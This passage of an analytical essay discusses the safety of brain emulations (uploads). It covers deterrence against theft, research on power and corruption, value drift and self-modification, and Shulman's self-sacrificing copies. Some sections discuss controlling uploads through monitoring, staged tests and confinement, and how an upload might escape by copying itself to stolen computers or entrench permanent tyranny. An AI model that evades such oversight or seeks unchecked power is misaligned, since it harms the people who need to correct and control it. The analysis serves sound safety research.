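With a 50% chance of being caught, the theft is worth 100 − 150 = −50, and she leaves the money alone. With a 5% chance, it is worth 100 − 15 = +85, and she takes it. She cares about the same things in both cases. Her decision changes at a one-in-three chance, where the theft's expected value is zero.

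Some people would not steal even if they were certain to get away with it. We can account for this by subtracting an amount for guilt, which the thief feels whether or not anyone finds out. The amount is zero for the bookkeeper, who feels no guilt, and 120 for a colleague who would feel guilty.

| | 50% chance of being caught | 5% chance of being caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeper (guilt of 0) | −50 | +85 |
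| Colleague (guilt of 120) | −170 | −35 |

Suppose that only the fear of getting caught keeps a bookkeeper from stealing, while a colleague wouldn't steal even in secret. Thieves often get caught where they work, so both have perfect records, and their employer can't tell which of them is held back by fear. If both became uploads with secret access to the accounts, the bookkeeper's upload would steal and the colleague's would not, though both would be accurate copies. A lifetime of good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of how an upload would act than it seems, unless the original also behaved well when nobody could have found out.

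Backups and copies change the size of the penalty. If the worst outcome for the upload is being restarted from last night's backup, the penalty might be 60 instead of 300. Even with a 50% chance of being caught, the theft then has an expected value of 100 − 30 = +70. A copy that would be deleted has as much to lose as anyone if it wants to survive itself, and less if it is content for another copy to carry on.

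But an upload could also be easier to catch than a person. Its operators might record everything it does, search its memory, or restart it from an earlier state to find out what it intended. If that raised the chance of being caught to 95%, theft would be worth −185, and the bookkeeper's upload would be more law-abiding than she was. Being uploaded can make someone more or less law-abiding, depending mostly on who controls the computers.

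People do not always weigh gains against losses before they act, and an upload that copied a person's impulses would not either. It might steal in anger even when it stood to lose more than it gained. But it could behave worse than the original without becoming wicked.

### What experiments on power have found

"Power corrupts" can mean that power changes what people want, or that it lets them do what they already wanted. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research, describes evidence for both. Power usually makes people feel entitled, but it also frees them to express themselves, so whether they behave well or badly may depend on the person.

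Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested this with games played for real money. According to Government Executive (2014), the participants came from a Swiss university and were randomly assigned to lead or follow. Only the leader chose how much everyone was paid, and could either benefit the group or earn more personally while shrinking the total. In a made-up example, a leader and three followers might each be due 10, for a total of 40, but the leader could instead take 15 and leave the followers 6 each, for a total of 33.

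Bendahan and colleagues varied the leaders' power by giving them more or fewer followers and more or less discretion over the payments. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more discretion each independently predicted more antisocial choices. The deterrence formula does not easily explain this, because even the weaker leaders had complete control over the payments and so had little to fear from their followers. The stronger leaders may have had more to gain, or may have come to think that taking more was acceptable.

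The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power". Suppose, again with made-up figures, that honest leaders cheat in one round out of ten and dishonest leaders in four. If power leads both groups to cheat in two more rounds, the honest leaders still cheat less than the dishonest ones, but three times as often as before. An upload of an honest person might likewise become less honest than the original while remaining more honest than most people.

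Antisocial choices were most common among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone before the game. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggest that feelings of entitlement explain this, because power might increase them most in people with high testosterone. An upload's engineers would have to choose its simulated hormone levels, so they might be tempted to set testosterone low. But Bendahan's team only measured the leaders' natural levels, so the study does not show that this would work. Something else about those leaders may have been responsible. Setting testosterone below the original's level would also make the upload a less accurate copy.

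Later work suggests that power can affect how people reason as well as what they take. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar paid experiment, again varying the number of followers and the leader's discretion. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when reasoning about ethical problems. The study extends Bendahan's work more than it repeats it, because the team also measured moral reasoning. But the result makes it harder to argue that power only removes the fear of punishment.

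*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) reports more hopeful results from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. The studies looked at moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour among people with a strong one.

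The two teams' findings may be compatible. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over others' money. A person can also be honest, in the sense of not cheating or lying, without thinking of themselves as especially moral. Still, the findings have different implications for whom to upload. DeCelles's evidence suggests that a volunteer with a strong moral identity might improve with power, while Bendahan's suggests that even a volunteer with a good record would need watching.

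The participants in these experiments had power over a few people and a modest amount of money for a short time, then went back to their normal lives. An upload might have power over millions of people for decades, with no one around it who could refuse an order. The studies make it reasonable to expect some people to behave worse when they gain power, but we cannot tell from them how much worse a person would become with a thousand times as much.

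### What autocrats can tell us

Some people have held nearly unlimited power for decades. Dearnaley points out that very few autocrats have served their citizens' interests well, and cites Stalin as one who did not. He acknowledges that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample".

The bias could be very large. Suppose one person in ten would rule brutally if given absolute power, and that such people are 20 times as likely as others to seek power and get it. Then the share of autocrats who are brutal is:

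(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 69%

So if two out of three autocrats on a list are brutal, we can't tell from the list alone whether power turns most people brutal or whether nine out of ten people would be decent rulers. Rulers who inherited a throne might be a better guide, since ambition did not put them there, though growing up as an heir presumably has its own effects.

Autocrats also face dangers that an upload might not. As Dearnaley says, dictators almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. An upload with well-hidden backups might feel safer and so be less inclined to arrest its rivals, but one that knew its enemies could delete it might be as fearful as any dictator.

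An upload could be worse than a human autocrat in two ways. First, a human autocrat needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. An upload could fill those jobs with copies of itself, which would start out sharing its opinions about who should be in charge, though they might later fight over it. Second, an upload might never die, whereas a human autocrat's death gives the country a chance to change course. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, warns that people who do not age or die could fix one set of values in place for a very long time and, in the worst cases, create a stable totalitarian state.

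Dearnaley does not believe that virtual palaces and servants would be enough for a digital dictator, even if it could have all it wanted without harming anyone. People also want security, the admiration of their peers, and for others to do things the way they think is right. These goals concern other people, so a private virtual world cannot satisfy them.

The autocrats' relevance depends on how people come to be uploaded. If a committee chose a modest volunteer, Stalin would be a poor comparison. But Dearnaley expects a race in which whoever uploads early and improves themselves fastest ends up in charge. That would favour the same kind of ambitious people who become autocrats, so autocrats would be a less biased guide to how uploads might behave.

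### Is a copied human safer than a designed AI?

Researchers call an AI aligned if its goals fit with what people want. Dearnaley thinks some writers make a dangerous mistake when they hope that an upload would be aligned automatically because it has human values. He argues that humans are not aligned with one another. A person can have human desires without caring about other people's, and if people cared about one another enough, they would never have needed locks or police. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but he thinks that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities could become "a micromanaging prescriptive autocrat".

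He concludes that uploading without aligned AI would be more dangerous than AI without uploading. He proposes building a well-aligned AI first and having it enforce the law on uploads, which ordinary police could not do. A commenter on the essay suggests relying on an upload instead if humanity could not align AI. The commenter argues that researchers could monitor and edit an upload because they would have complete access to its workings and already know a good deal about brains. The commenter calls this dystopian but would accept it to save humanity.

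Dearnaley counts an agent as aligned only if it has no selfish desires at all, which he says would make it more like an angel than a saint. No upload could meet that standard, but neither can the surgeons and pilots people trust with their lives. An upload could want a bigger house than its neighbour's and still refuse to hurt anyone to get one. Safety depends mostly on whether the upload would do something catastrophic, and it might not need to be nearly as selfless as Dearnaley requires to avoid that.

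Another writer is more optimistic about a finished upload. He accepts that it would be very powerful and cut off from humanity, but he thinks it would be aligned, or mostly so, and that the risk would probably be worth taking because AI already threatens human survival. He still opposes research on brain emulation, because researchers would learn to copy parts of the brain before they could copy a whole person, and AI companies could use those parts to build more capable systems without human values.

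He also worries about builders who fill the gaps in an emulation with machine learning. A program trained to perform well might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, because it was learning in an inhuman way.

The 2026 memo expresses doubt about even accurate copies. It predicts that emulation will almost certainly come after highly capable AI, whose developers will have spent far more effort on studying and testing it than anyone has spent on an upload. It says it is not obvious that humans are as trustworthy as such systems, and even less obvious that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. It adds that an imperfect copy might act as if drunk or insane.

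These writers compare uploads with different kinds of AI. Uploads look terrible to Dearnaley, who compares them with an ideal AI that nobody has built, and fairly good to the opponent of emulation research, who compares them with an AI that nobody knows how to align. Next to the AI systems in the memo, which developers have tested at length, uploads look expensive and risky. Whether a copied human is the safer choice depends largely on how well people can align AI by the time they can copy a person.

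The sources also disagree about which kind of mind is easier to understand. 80,000 Hours suggests that people might understand emulations better because they have so much experience of other humans. The memo says that researchers can see much more of what goes on inside language models. Both could be right, since a friend may be able to guess what an upload will do in familiar situations without being able to find the reason in its program. 80,000 Hours also points out that building uploads first would not make other AI go away, so humanity might have to survive two dangerous changes instead of one.

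### When familiar values give no clear answer

Wei Dai also suspects that human values, like machine-learning systems, are reliable only in conditions similar to those that shaped them, and may give nearly random answers in other conditions. If people gain a lot of power very quickly, their moral development may not keep up.

Suppose a fair-minded woman believes in one person, one vote, and her upload makes a thousand copies of itself before an election. Each copy thinks, feels and pays its bills, so each may sincerely believe that it deserves a vote. Her neighbours may just as sincerely believe that she is stuffing the ballot box. She is as fair as she was before, but she formed her idea of fairness in a world where people could not copy themselves. Dearnaley proposes that the copies share one vote, but this is a new rule, and she could reject it without giving up any of her earlier beliefs.

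Wei Dai gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings evolve by accident. He asks whether the player may switch the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether it matters that an identical copy is running elsewhere. He doubts that our gut feelings are a reliable guide to such questions, several of which an upload would face about itself.

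One reader disagreed, arguing that abstract reasoning leads people astray and gut feelings keep them safe, as when someone has a grand theory that justifies killing a whole class of people and only instinct makes them feel it is wrong. Wei Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. Another reader argued that people can notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation and think it through, and that careful reasoning has worked quite well in a world very unlike the one in which humans evolved. That is true, but an upload might have only weeks to adjust to its powers, whereas people had centuries to get used to cities and writing.

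Nobody has measured how unfamiliar conditions can become before human values fail, so this argument supports caution more than a prediction of disaster. If unfamiliar conditions are the problem, familiar ones might prevent it. Wei Dai suggests that uploads living in a safe virtual environment, with company and nobody trying to manipulate them, could be more trustworthy than people in the real world. He would have them guide a powerful AI instead of using the power themselves.

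### Whether an upload could steal more computers

An upload's power also depends on how secure other people's computers are. Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing power from theft. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

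Going by the memo's figures, the first uploads would probably find it hard to escape by copying themselves. An upload of two million gigabytes would take more than 18 days to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy would then need about 20,000 advanced chips with very fast links between them, so it could not hide on thousands of home computers. The chips' owner would probably notice it. A much smaller program that behaved like the upload would be easier to smuggle out, and an upload that stayed where it was could still steal money or secrets.

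For a similar reason, Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer to develop emulation sooner. On slow computers, its effects would arrive gradually, and society would have time to adapt. If engineers learned to emulate brains only after computers had become vastly more powerful, a million fast copies might follow the first upload almost at once. This risk is greater if capable AI comes first, as expected in the memo, because the AI industry is already building the computers.

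They also suggest, as a weaker prediction, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first uploads. A larger group would make it harder for one upload to dominate the rest. But the builders would not yet know which details mattered, so the copies might not act like their originals.

### The moral cost of restraint

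People could limit an upload's power by isolating, watching and testing it, but this may wrong the upload if it has interests. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional emulation, Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company confines her, monitors her thoughts, and tricks her into believing she has escaped to see what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again.

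Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company plausibly commits: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several of these are also the most obvious ways to control an upload.

| Restraint | What it guards against | The wrong it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the upload on isolated computers | Theft, escape and unauthorised copying | Confinement |
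| Record its actions and thoughts | Crimes that nobody would detect | Surveillance |
| Stage false opportunities to misbehave | Good conduct that is only for show | Deception |
| Delete copies that fail a test | Dangerous copies | Destruction |
| Edit its motives | Harmful goals | Brainwashing |
| Limit its abilities | More power than anyone can control | Stunting |

The experiment with a hundred copies and an open cash box would involve at least two of these. The testers would have to deceive the copies about their situation, and then decide what to do with a hundred people after the experiment ended.

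The company might plead self-defence, but Bradley and Saad reply that it created the danger itself, knowing the risks. It might say that Emma's life contains enough pleasure to make up for the harm. They answer, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that getting a colleague a pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. But if every company reasoned this way, their fear of one another would start a race between them.

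Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that an emulation has interests like a person's is enough to require a justification, so nobody needs to be sure that an upload would be conscious. In one stage of their story, Emma goes through about ten million years of experience in just under two years. By the memo's figures, that would take a million emulations running at five times human speed on 20 billion chips, about 500 times its estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2026. This is no objection to the story, which takes place in the 2080s, but it does mean that early developers could not mistreat uploads on such a scale, though mistreating even one would still be bad.

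Unlike an upload of one particular person, Emma could not agree to her treatment beforehand, because she did not yet exist. A volunteer could agree before the scan to isolation, monitoring and surprise tests, much as athletes agree to random drug tests, and an accurate upload would remember agreeing. Bradley and Saad would probably still object. They think that consent has to be informed, which is hard to combine with systematic deception, and that it has to last as the person changes. If an upload withdrew its consent after a month, its operators would have to either hold it against its will or accept the risk of releasing it.

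Harsh restraint also carries a practical risk, because it could give a decent upload a motive to break out that it would not otherwise have had. Dearnaley notes that few people would agree to be uploaded if it meant becoming a slave, and that uploads would be as angry as anyone else at being treated as second-class citizens. If the bookkeeper were held this way, her freedom would be part of what she stood to gain by breaking the rules.

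Some restraints would harm the upload much more than others. Editing its motives interferes with who it is, and might defeat the purpose of copying somebody. Limiting it to one copy at human speed takes away nothing that its original had. A person who cannot have a thousand copies does not seem to be a victim, though Bradley and Saad might count even this limit as stunting, since they think it wrong to hold back someone's abilities for other people's benefit. An upload under this limit would also face temptations closer to those its original was known to resist. Dearnaley similarly suggests forbidding most of the new powers, except a few harmless ones such as backups, or allowing them only to uploads that accept close supervision.

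## How an upload's values could change over time

An upload limited to one copy at human speed could still come to want different things from its original, because experience changes people's values. A man who despises money at twenty may care about it a good deal at forty, and an accurate upload made at twenty should be able to change in the same way. A lasting change in values is called value drift, and it shows that the upload is inaccurate only if the original would not have changed as the upload did.

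An upload's values could come to differ from the original's if its learning rules are wrong, because the same experiences would then change it differently. An upload could also edit its own mind, which people can do only crudely, with drugs or surgery. And if people copy some uploads more than others, the values of a typical upload can change even though no individual upload has changed.

### An emulation that cannot learn

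The 2026 memo that estimated how many chips an upload would need also distinguishes four speeds at which a brain changes.

| Timescale | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Milliseconds | Each neuron's voltage, and whether it fires |
| Up to a few seconds | Temporary strengthening or weakening of connections |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting strengthening or weakening of connections |
| Days to weeks | New connections form and old ones disappear |

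Its author thinks that scientists understand the fastest changes well, but understand changes less well the slower they are. Most brain models, including the simulated flies, leave out the slower changes and keep their connections fixed. The author expects a human emulation of this sort to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could follow a conversation while the words were still affecting its neurons' activity, but once that activity faded it would remember nothing it had been told, even that its father had died.

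Fixing an upload's neural connections would also prevent most value drift, since the upload couldn't learn to be greedier or kinder. But it would soon stop acting as the original would have, because the original would have kept learning from new events.

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by plasticity, from completely static connections to connections that grow and disappear. Their survey, which they say offers only a glimpse of the subject, doesn't address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. In every species they cover, the longest recordings of neural activity span at most a hundredth of the animal's life. So even for a worm, nobody has the data to check whether an emulation would change over a lifetime as the animal does.

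### How a wrong learning rule can go unnoticed

A simple learning rule strengthens a connection whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active. Let x be the activity of the sending neuron, y the activity of the receiving neuron and w the strength of the connection. At each step, w changes by:

Δw = 0.1 × xy

Oja's rule, a well-known refinement, adds a term that weakens the connection as it grows:

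Δw = 0.1 × (xy − y²w)

Suppose x stays at 1 and the receiving neuron has no other input, so y equals w. If w starts at 0.5, one step raises it to 0.55 under the simple rule and to about 0.54 under Oja's, a difference a researcher might not notice. After 50 steps, w is about 59 under the simple rule and has settled at 1 under Oja's.

Real synapses seem to need balancing terms of this sort. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes how several rules can operate at one synapse on different timescales. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, researchers used an automated search to find thousands of sets of four rules that kept a simulated network stable, though most of the rules were unstable on their own. A builder who got only three of the four rules right might therefore produce an upload whose brain activity ran out of control. That failure would be obvious, but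 a stable but slightly wrong rule could do more harm because people would go on trusting the upload.

### Why the rules are hard to measure

To work out the rule by which a synapse changes, a researcher needs to know how strong it was before and after a period of activity, and what that activity was. The microscopes that show synapses in the most detail work on dead tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* calls identifying the brain's learning rules an open challenge, because nobody can directly record changes in synapses on a large scale.

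A single neuron can follow at least two rules for strengthening its synapses. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) tracked synapses in living mice as they learned, comparing two sets of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. On the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active at the same time as its neighbours. On the basal dendrites, close to the cell body, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active when the neuron itself fired. Preventing the neuron from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect it on the apical ones.

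Chou, Dudek and colleagues (2026), in *The diversity of the plasticitome*, reject the idea of a universal learning rule. They say that many rules operate across the brain, and that these vary with the type of synapse, the type of neuron, the neuromodulators present, age and disease. They call the full set of rules the "plasticitome", and nobody has charted it. In one experiment they describe, the same pattern of activity strengthened connections between excitatory neurons but weakened connections from excitatory neurons to a type of inhibitory neuron.

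Body chemistry affects what a brain learns as well as how it acts. In the mouse cortex, high concentrations of a growth factor called IGF-I made it easier to strengthen connections between neurons, while lower concentrations prevented strengthening. In animals with diabetes, stimulating the whiskers weakened connections that it would normally have strengthened. An upload with the wrong level of a simulated hormone might therefore behave like the original when first tested, but learn the wrong things from its experiences over the following year.

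Researchers can also try to infer a learning rule from recordings of neurons' activity, but different rules can produce the same activity. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) showed this in a simulated network of three neurons sending signals to a fourth. They generated activity with Oja's rule and then trained two programs against each other. The first proposed learning rules, and the second tried to distinguish the activity they produced from the activity produced by Oja's rule. The first program found several rules whose activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of Oja's rule, although the connections developed quite differently.

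The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete for anything beyond these particular simulations. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) found more hopeful evidence, also in simulations, that summary statistics of a network's activity or connections were enough to tell several candidate learning rules apart. But those researchers chose among rules they already knew, while Ramesh's team searched through all the rules a flexible program could represent. Someone trying to copy a brain would face a problem closer to the one Ramesh's team faced.

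Testing what a network can do doesn't show which learning rule it uses. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* describes two searches, from the same starting point, for a rule that would let a network recognise familiar inputs. The searches found two different rules that worked. An upload with the wrong learning rule could likewise recognise its old friends, yet learn something different from a quarrel with one of them than the original would.

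As a more direct approach, the memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, then preserving them and reading out their chemistry. Each neuron would provide only one measurement because reading it out destroys it. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed. Its author expects people to differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so most of this work might need to be done only once. However, neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a brain.

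### The comparison with long-term drug use

The memo's author predicts that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would still be coherent, but would diverge from its original much as someone might after taking a drug for a long time. It would be recognisably similar, but would learn, handle emotions and behave towards people differently. The evidence is that small chemical changes can have noticeable effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotions. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking survives errors better than learning does.

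This is a reasonable guess, but drugs are an imperfect comparison. They immediately change how neurons respond and also affect how connections change later, so a person's altered behaviour after a year on a drug may not come from altered learning. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, since many people take antidepressants for years and their families still know them as the same people. But a drug acts on a brain that can adapt to it. The memo adds that bad learning rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach, where the experience of patients would be no guide.

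### When a small bias adds up

Suppose a wrong learning rule makes an upload a little more suspicious each day than its original would have become. Write d for the difference between them, in standard deviations of suspicion among people in general. Each day adds a bias of 0.01, and some process may correct a fraction c of the difference that has already built up:

d(tomorrow) = d(today) + 0.01 − c × d(today)

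| Days | Nothing corrects the difference | 5% of it disappears each day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 365 | 3.65 | 0.20 |

With no correction, the difference after a year is 365 × 0.01 = 3.65. If the original would have been average in suspicion, the upload is now more suspicious than all but about one person in 7,600. With 5% correction, the difference stops growing at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, where the daily correction equals the daily bias. The upload is then more suspicious than about 58% of people.

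These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the bias or the correction. But they show that the size of the daily error can matter less than whether anything opposes it. It also matters whether the errors consistently go in the same direction. If the upload were equally likely to become 0.01 more or 0.01 less suspicious each day, the errors would mostly cancel, and the typical difference after a year would be about 0.19 even with no correction.

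Other people can correct some of the changes in a person's values. If a man grows too suspicious, his sister may tell him so, or a colleague may repeatedly prove honest. An upload could get the same help if it stayed in touch with them, though a suspicious upload might cut off contact. The brain also has processes that keep its activity within a normal range, but returning a neuron to its usual firing rate would not necessarily restore a person's trust in his colleagues.

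It would be hard to tell early on which column of the table an upload was in. After a month, the two columns differ by 0.14 standard deviations, too little for a personality questionnaire to detect reliably in one person. An upload running at five times human speed would reach the last row of the table in 73 days.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Builders who couldn't measure the brain's learning rules could train a program to supply them. The opponent of emulation research expects an upload built this way to seem human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it is much easier to reward a program for working well than for working like a person. A component trained to fill a gap would therefore make the emulation more capable without making it much more like its original.

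The table shows why training might not catch this. A bias of 0.01 a day comes to about 0.0004 over an hour of recorded activity, which is far too small to notice. A program trained to match hour-long recordings could get the bias wrong with almost no effect on its training score.

How far the worry applies depends on what the program learns from. Training a human emulation to perform tasks, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their fly model, would invite this problem. A program trained on how real synapses change would stay closer to biology. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* describes a method of this kind, which adjusts the numbers in a readable formula until it fits recordings of neurons or behaviour. Researchers can inspect a formula for a missing balancing term, which is harder with a large trained network. But they would still need the data, and Ramesh's team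 showed that a wrong formula can fit the data. On present evidence, the critic is right that staying close to biology makes the project very difficult again.

### Why an upload might protect its values

An upload with access to its own program could change itself on purpose. An agent that can choose its own goals might seem likely to choose easy ones. Ines's upload, for example, could edit itself so that crossword puzzles gave it as much satisfaction as it now expects from proving its theorem.

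In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when an agent would edit its own values. They started from Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent has a reason to keep its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future self still has it. They found that being able to edit itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what an edit will do and judges the results by its present values. Ines's upload meets this condition if it asks whether the theorem will get proved after the edit. It foresees that the theorem won't be, so it doesn't make the edit. If it asks instead how satisfied it will feel afterward, it makes the edit and turns to crosswords.

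People don't consistently ask either question. Someone may refuse a drug because of what it would do to their ambitions, yet watch television all evening because it is pleasant. An accurate upload would be just as inconsistent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the upload would keep its values.

Protecting its values might also give an upload a good reason to edit its impulses. The woman who wants to stay sober on weeknights has an urge to drink when she is exhausted, and her upload could weaken that urge. Its values would stay the same and have more influence over what it did. By her own standards it would be a better agent, but it would predict her behavior less accurately, because it would walk past the wine shop on evenings when she would have gone in.

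### Mistakes and small steps

Everitt's agents always choose the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what could happen to agents that don't. They studied an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time, cares less about outcomes the further off they are, and makes choices that fall short of the best by at most a small amount, ε. If it values each step at a fraction γ of the step before, then the most it could lose after t steps of self-editing, compared with an agent that never edited itself, is:

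loss = ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

With an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.9, the maximum possible loss is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, so the agent may now achieve nothing its original self cared about. The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. An edit that does enormous harm much later counts as only a tiny mistake today, and the agent doesn't reliably avoid mistakes that small.

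Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals. Those agents may lose something, but they don't edit themselves into a state that is worse by their own standards. People clearly choose imperfectly, so the result is a warning about uploads. However, the formula gives the most an agent could lose, not what a typical one would, and it assumes that nobody steps in to correct the agent.

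An upload could also lose its values through a series of edits, even if it considered each one carefully. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. He refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then someone offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, and he decides that he could safely take five. By the time he considers a sixth, he is only 95% as reluctant to kill as he was at first, and he sees little harm in going down to 90%. Once there, he sees little harm in 85%. He could keep approving small changes like these until he became someone who would have horrified the original Gandhi.

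The essay's remedy is for Gandhi to commit himself to a limit while he still cares about it. He could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. An upload could also save a copy of itself before the first edit, which a person can't do. Each time the upload wanted to change something about itself, its operators could wake that copy and ask for its consent. The copy would compare the proposed upload with the starting point rather than with the latest version, so small changes could not add up unnoticed.

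This arrangement would have drawbacks. Waking the copy could take 20,000 chips, and the copy might object to being put back into storage. The copy would also know nothing the upload had learned since the copy was made. If the upload had discovered over ten years that it was wrong about something important, it would have to persuade a copy without those ten years of experience.

### Endorsed change and corruption

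A change in an upload's values isn't always a loss. Most people would say that Ines's upload had learned something if it read about factory farming and stopped eating virtual meat on principle. But if a technician adjusted its simulated dopamine until it cared only about gambling, most would say the technician had damaged it. The upload may be equally content after either change.

An upload's approval, whether before or after a change, is not enough to settle whether the change counts as endorsed. Suppose the woman's exhausted upload buys wine on Thursday and then deletes its capacity to regret drinking. On Friday it approves of the deletion, because the part of it that would have objected is gone. Requiring approval in advance can rule out good changes. A severely depressed man may be convinced that nothing in life is worth doing, and refuse a safe cure because he believes it would leave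 him with the delusion that things are fine. He would probably be grateful if he took it, but if only his earlier judgement counted, his recovery would be classed as a kind of corruption.

How the change came about is better evidence. A change looks more like learning if the upload could explain its reasons to its earlier self, and would have changed back if it found those reasons were false. It looks more like corruption if it would happen regardless of the facts, or if it weakens the judgement the upload needs to notice mistakes. Deleting regret shows both signs of corruption. The depressed man's cure is a harder case because it works by chemistry and not by argument, but it seems to restore his judgement.

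Uploads could make some of these cases easier to settle. Operators could run an edited copy beside an unedited one, show both the same evidence and let them argue. If the unedited copy changed its mind after hearing the other's reasons, that would be some evidence that the edit was an improvement, but not proof, since the edit might only have made the other copy more persuasive.

### When some uploads copy faster than others

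The values of a whole population of uploads can change even if every individual keeps its own. Suppose there are 100 uploads. Ninety-nine belong to lines that double every two months, because they insist on time off and ask permission before anyone copies them. One belongs to a line that doubles every month, because it will accept any job on any terms. After t months:

slower lines: 99 × 2^(t/2)

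faster line: 2^t

| Months | Slower lines | Faster line | Faster line's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 6 | 792 | 64 | 7% |
| 12 | 6,336 | 4,096 | 39% |
| 18 | 50,688 | 262,144 | 84% |
| 24 | 405,504 | 16,777,216 | 98% |

At the start, almost all uploads would value their free time. Two years later, almost none would, even though no upload had changed its mind and every copy might still act exactly as its original would.

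The population in the last row would need far more chips than the world has, but the shares don't depend on unlimited growth. If there were only enough computers for 100 uploads and operators deleted the surplus from both groups in proportion to their size, the faster line would still make up 98% of uploads after two years, because the ratio between the groups would still double every two months.

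Selection could also work among copies of one person. If small differences in experience made one copy of an accountant more obedient than the others, and employers kept copying that one, the typical copy would become more obedient than the original accountant had ever been.

### Shulman's self-sacrificing copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that the fastest-growing lines of uploads would be superorganisms, his term for groups of related copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group.

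Shulman begins by noting that people work much better at some times than at others, and not at all while asleep. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. He thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. An employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, use the best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. He thinks this could matter even more. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment, while members of a superorganism would accept it.

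Shulman then adds competition, starting from Hanson's picture of an economy of copied workers. As long as an upload can earn more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy. The new copies compete for work, which drives wages down, and for computers, which drives rents up, until a wage barely covers the rent. Suppose ordinary uploads produce $10 of work an hour and members of a superorganism produce $11. Once competition pushes the hourly rent for a computer to $10.50, only the superorganism can pay it. A country could forbid this, but Shulman expects that it would then fall behind countries that allowed it. He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population, ordinary individuals would consider it a disaster, while a superorganism could replace its losses with new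 copies.

Shulman thinks existing people's values could already lead their uploads to accept deletion. Some people believe that they would survive as long as someone psychologically continuous with them did, and could see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would die for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her projects. An upload about to become two copies would want them to care about each other, since it cares about both.

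In a superorganism, operators would prevent value drift by replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change it. This would preserve the saved copy's values, good or bad. Operators could then staff a police force or an army with millions of copies whose views never changed. Shulman points out that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

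Competition could also undermine this stability. If an edit made uploads more productive but carried some risk of insanity or altered values, a group that refused it might no longer be able to pay its rent. Shulman fears that a long series of such edits could produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would consider worthless.

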